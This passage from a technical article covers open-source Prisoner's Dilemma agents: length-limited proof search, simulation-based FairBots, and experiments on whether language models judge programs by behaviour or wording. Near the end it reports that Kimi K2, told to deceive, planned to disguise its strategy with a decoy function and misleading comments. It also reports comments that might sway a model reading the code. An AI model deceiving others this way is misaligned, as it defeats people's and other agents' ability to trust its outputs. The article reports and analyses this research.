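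The allowance protects programs that are merely long, such as one with a lot of unused code, but not every program that is hard to analyse. For example, a program might check all proofs of up to n symbols for a contradiction, defect if it finds one, and otherwise cooperate. Since PA is consistent, the program always cooperates. To prove this, the system has to prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols reaches a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that the shortest proof of that statement has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero.

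If ε were one half, multiplying n by 100 would add only two digits to the program but make this minimum ten times longer. The minimum therefore grows exponentially with the length of the program's code, and an allowance such as 7ℓ² eventually falls short. No computable function G solves the problem, because an agent that searches up to k + G(ℓ) characters still halts on every input. If it ever treats two opponents differently, then by the earlier proof it also treats some pair of provably equivalent programs differently.

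### DupocBot against CupodBot

With unlimited proofs, a match between DupocBot and CupodBot is easy to work out. DupocBot becomes FairBot, with the formula □p, and CupodBot has the formula ¬□¬p. At world 0, FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At every later world, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so FairBot earns 5 and CupodBot earns 0.

Critch and colleagues conjectured the same result for large k but could not prove it. Exchanging C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, but this symmetry isn't enough for a proof, because the exchange doesn't change how the proof checker represents the two moves. If the system codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a proof about one move might be slightly longer than the matching proof about the other, so one program's proof might fit within k when the other's does not.

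Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem with a proof system that treats the moves symmetrically. The system is PA plus two symbols, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one symbol is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange must also correctly change the names of programs inside sentences, so those names contain the two symbols too.

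1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. Exchanging the two moves turns the first statement into the second. Both programs have the same limit, so the two searches succeed or fail together.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would have found a proof of something false, which is impossible in a sound system.
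4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, whereas the results from Löb's theorem hold only for large k. But the argument depends on exactly how the programs are written. If someone rewrote CupodBot in another style or gave it a different limit, it would no longer be DupocBot's mirror image and the argument would not apply.

### Machine-checked results and open matches

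Critch and colleagues did not specify their proof system but assumed that it was efficient in certain ways, including that E(k) is at most proportional to k. For their own system, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough for Löb's theorem, which uses the bound only for proofs that are very short compared with k. But if E(k) really grew like k¹⁶, Critch's allowance would be much larger, since G(ℓ) would have to grow faster than ℓ¹⁶. E(k) may actually grow far more slowly than that.

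The Lean 4 version has about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 prove this bound. Language models wrote most of the code. Lean checks the proofs, so a reader does not have to trust the models, but still has to accept ten definitions, including those of a program, a proof's length and a match.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake about DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues, who had described the program, stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, it defects against every opponent when k is large enough. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the implication, because the "if" part would be false, and DIMCID would then defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does. Modal UDT pressed the safe button for a similar reason.

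Lean confirms the results of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match with its own copy. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. The unlimited PrudentBot avoided a related difficulty by using PA+1. A length-limited PrudentBot exists, but whether it and DupocBot cooperate and earn 3 each, or defect and earn 1 each, depends on the open question.

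Another open match, between CupodTrollBot and DupocBot, shows how much the wording of a program might matter. CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is exactly CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot only because this search fails. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove this failure within its own length limit, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

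A version of CupodTrollBot could skip the proof search and compare its opponent's source code directly with CupodBot's. For large k, this version makes the same move as the original against every opponent. DupocBot can easily prove that the new version cooperates, so it and DupocBot each earn 3. If no short enough proof exists that the original cooperates, DupocBot defects against it, and the original earns 0.

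## Do simulators and language models respond to behaviour or to wording?

A program can find out what its opponent does by running the opponent's code instead of searching for a proof. The result mostly doesn't depend on how the code is written. A language model can also read the code and choose a response, but experiments from 2025 don't settle whether rewording a program changes how a model plays against it.

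### Running the opponent

Two programs that run each other would normally loop forever, but the ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by occasionally choosing its move without looking at its opponent. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, defines the program, which he had proposed in 2019, as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent on ε-grounded FairBot's source code and make the same move as the opponent.

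Suppose two copies play each other with ε = 0.05, and let N be the average number of nested simulations that one copy sets off. A copy starts a simulation with probability 0.95, and the simulated program sets off N more on average. So N = 0.95 × (1 + N), which gives N = 0.95/0.05 = 19. With two players, a match takes 38 simulations on average. The number per player varies widely, and about one player in 170 sets off 100 or more.

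The last program in a chain cooperates because it took the first step, and every program before it copies that move. So two copies cooperate whenever they finish, and they finish with probability 1.

The second step uses the opponent's code only to run it. ε-grounded FairBot therefore treats two opponents the same if they cooperate with it equally often, whatever comments their code contains, and it needs no proof that they behave alike. It responds to what the opponent actually does, but for programs that halt, this is closer to provable behaviour than it might seem. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is itself a computational proof of what the program does.

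ε-grounded FairBot comes close to being the copier that cannot exist. Suppose its opponent runs ε-grounded FairBot on the opponent's own code and returns the opposite move. If ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability c, the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − c. By the two steps above, c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − c), so c = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.05, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates about 51% of the time and its opponent about 49%. The chance of stopping gives the match a result, but the copy is slightly inexact.

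Other programs can still respond to ε-grounded FairBot's own text, as KeyBot does to FairBot's.

### The costs of simulation

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes does. With ε = 0.05, it averages 0.95 against DefectBot, and DefectBot averages 1.2. Both would score 1 if ε-grounded FairBot always defected. DefectBot's author would still do better by submitting a cooperator, which would score 3.

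This incentive disappears if ε is too large. Suppose an opponent that normally cooperates starts to defect with a small probability δ. It gains 2 points each time it defects, because it earns 5 instead of 3. But ε-grounded FairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)δ, and the opponent loses 3 points each time FairBot defects. The change doesn't raise the opponent's score if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε can be at most 1/3.

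The other drawback is that ε-grounded FairBot runs forever if its opponent does, unless it cooperates without simulating the opponent. Because it doesn't always halt, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it from ignoring the wording of its opponent's source code.

A tournament organiser could stop slow programs and count them as defectors, but this would make wording matter again. Two programs might always make the same move, and only the faster one would finish in time.

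Simulation has an advantage over proof when a program is easy to run but hard to reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about.

### Simulators against proof-based agents

FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot use different methods, but they cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proves this using Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and F the statement that FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot.

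1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □E → F.
2. If FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whether it takes its first step or its second. PA can check both cases, so it proves F → E.
3. Together these give □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so both earn 3.

PA has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld models a random program as one that also receives a random string of bits. If ε is 1/16, the program takes its first step when the first four bits are all 0.

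PrudentBot needs a small change, because ε-grounded FairBot doesn't always defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires a proof in PA+1 only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

A fourth program, CIMCIC, cooperates if PA proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. When the opponent is ε-grounded FairBot, that implication follows directly from the opponent's definition, without Löb's theorem.

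Oesterheld's theorem covers every pairing of FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot. If ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε, both programs cooperate and neither author can gain by submitting a different program. The limit of 2/3 assumes a payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator. With a payoff of 5, the limit is the 1/3 calculated above, so ε = 0.05 is small enough in either game. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these four programs.

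The theorem relies on an idealised proof search that always gives an answer. To play against a FairBot that uses this search, ε-grounded FairBot would have to run a search that no ordinary computer could complete. Oesterheld sets this problem aside because Critch had already dealt with FairBots that limit proof length.

### Simulation with three players

ε-grounded FairBot doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, it starts 1.9 simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. The process finishes only about 5% of the time.

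Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number T, which sets the maximum depth of its simulations. If T is 0, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players and alters their random numbers so that programs of the same kind draw lower values of T. If the programs store results instead of repeating simulations, their average running time is finite.

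If these programs share a source of random numbers, any combination of average payoffs that is possible in the game can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit that player to. Moshe Tennenholtz had proved a similar result in 2004 for programs that compare source code.

Without shared random numbers, simulators cannot match Tennenholtz's result. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A single defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If the other two respond by hiring a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Programs that compare source code can sustain full cooperation, because an author who wants to defect has to submit different source code.

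However, a simulator sees only how the others act at smaller depths than its own. A pirate can cooperate at small depths and defect at large ones, and the others notice only if they happen to simulate more deeply. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulators cannot make such defections unprofitable for every pirate, so an equilibrium is impossible in this game if the pirates ignore each other's text.

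They call a program "simulationist" if it uses the other players' code only by running it, and only against the other players or other simulationist programs. The last condition resembles the rule that a modal agent's helpers must also be modal. It excludes a program that runs its opponent against BlueEyedBot.

The version with shared random numbers does respond to one detail of how programs work. It checks whether a simulated program reads its private random numbers, because some equilibria require punishing this. It cannot check whether those numbers affect the program's move, because of Rice's theorem. It could therefore punish a program that reads a private random number and ignores it, while sparing an otherwise identical program that never reads one.

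### Can language models see past the wording?

Proofs and simulations both have trouble with arbitrary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament with open source code ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. A language model can at least try to interpret any program.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested twelve language models on 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to check the predictions.

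The test varied the wording while keeping behaviour fixed. One version removed the comments and replaced informative class names with neutral ones. Another also replaced the names of variables and functions with meaningless strings. The table gives the share of correct predictions for five of the models.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
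| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, reasoning step by step | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B), answering at once | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that replacing the names had only a minor effect. This is true of the best models, but GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 Coder's by 19. These two models seem to have relied partly on names, which an opponent's author can choose freely.

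A model can also have similar average accuracy on two versions and still give different answers about individual programs. Between the last two columns, o4-mini's accuracy fell by 3.8 points, or about nine programs. Its answers may have changed on many more, since new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out in the average. Some changes could be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. The instructions for the last version also warned the models that the names were meaningless, which an opponent's author would not do.

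The main limitation is that the models only predicted moves. A model could predict a program's moves correctly and still respond differently if the program's code contained a friendly comment.

### Language models that write the programs

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, the model described a strategy for each player in words and then turned it into a Python program. It received the opponent's previous program before writing the next one. The programs also received each other's current source code, and they played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid.

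Some players had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and relied more on earlier moves, often following variants of "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's previous move. But the model still adapted to the opponent's code between stages. A second model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9% of the strategies after the first stage as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

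The language model judged the meaning of the opponent's code, while the programs mostly responded to recorded moves. At least one program also simulated its opponent. In the Coin Game, under instructions to deceive, it predicted the opponent's next move using a rule the model had found in the opponent's earlier code. The model's written plan was to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments, though the finished program contained neither. Such a disguise would work only against a reader who trusts the wording.

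In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that use text-matching tools, such as keyword searches, to cooperate with similar programs. Two programs, written without coordination, played 20 rounds in each of ten runs. They cooperated on 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation.

These results don't show that text matching produced the cooperation. The instructions also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, and two programs that follow tit for tat keep cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. None of the experiments in which programs played each other changed a program's wording while keeping its behaviour fixed.

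*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses o4-mini in a similar way. The model reads the opponent's program and writes one in reply. Software runs the two programs together and reports errors and scores, and the model revises its program. The two players take turns doing this.

Three of their four tasks were games with three actions per player, in which both players always receive the same payoff, so their interests never conflict. In two of these games, the combined payoff quickly reached its maximum (6 in one, 22 in the other). In the third, the players reached the best outcome after one revision. The fourth task, in which two players had to collect food together on a grid, gave unstable results. The best attempts scored about 0.554, close to the highest score observed, but the average fell in later stages. The experiments did not include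 a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The programs didn't receive the opponent's code, so they did not match its text or simulate it. Only the language model read the code, and Lin and colleagues describe the model as responding to the code's inferred meaning. But the final programs in one game contained comments addressed to the other player, such as "Please match me." These comments can't affect a program's moves, but they might affect the model that reads them. Lin and colleagues did not test this by removing the comments and asking for a new reply.

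The 2025 experiments therefore don't show whether language models play the same way against programs that behave alike but are worded differently. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may depend less on names and comments.

### Strategies written in ordinary language

In the tournament that Glass describes, the strategies are short documents in English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with a recipient or keeps all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient. The model judges the documents by their meaning, and Glass states that this judgement is robust to paraphrase, though the model sometimes misreads a strategy.

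Glass also calls a strategy extensional if it treats behaviourally equivalent strategies alike. But Glass counts two strategies as equivalent only if they make the same decisions and every strategy in the tournament makes the same decision about both, so every strategy in the tournament is automatically extensional.

The definition would exclude at least one of the nine strategies in the first tournament if strategies only had to make the same decisions to count as equivalent. Mirror, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability made identical decisions, sharing with everyone except the strategy that never shares. Cooperation coalition shared with Mirror but not with the other two, so it would not be extensional.

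This doesn't prove that wording made the difference, because the three documents also state different rules. Those rules might lead to different decisions about strategies outside the tournament, which may have affected the model's judgement. Glass had two other language models judge the same documents, but that tests the effect of changing the judge, not the wording. A direct test would paraphrase Mirror's document without changing its rule and check whether Cooperation coalition still shares with it.
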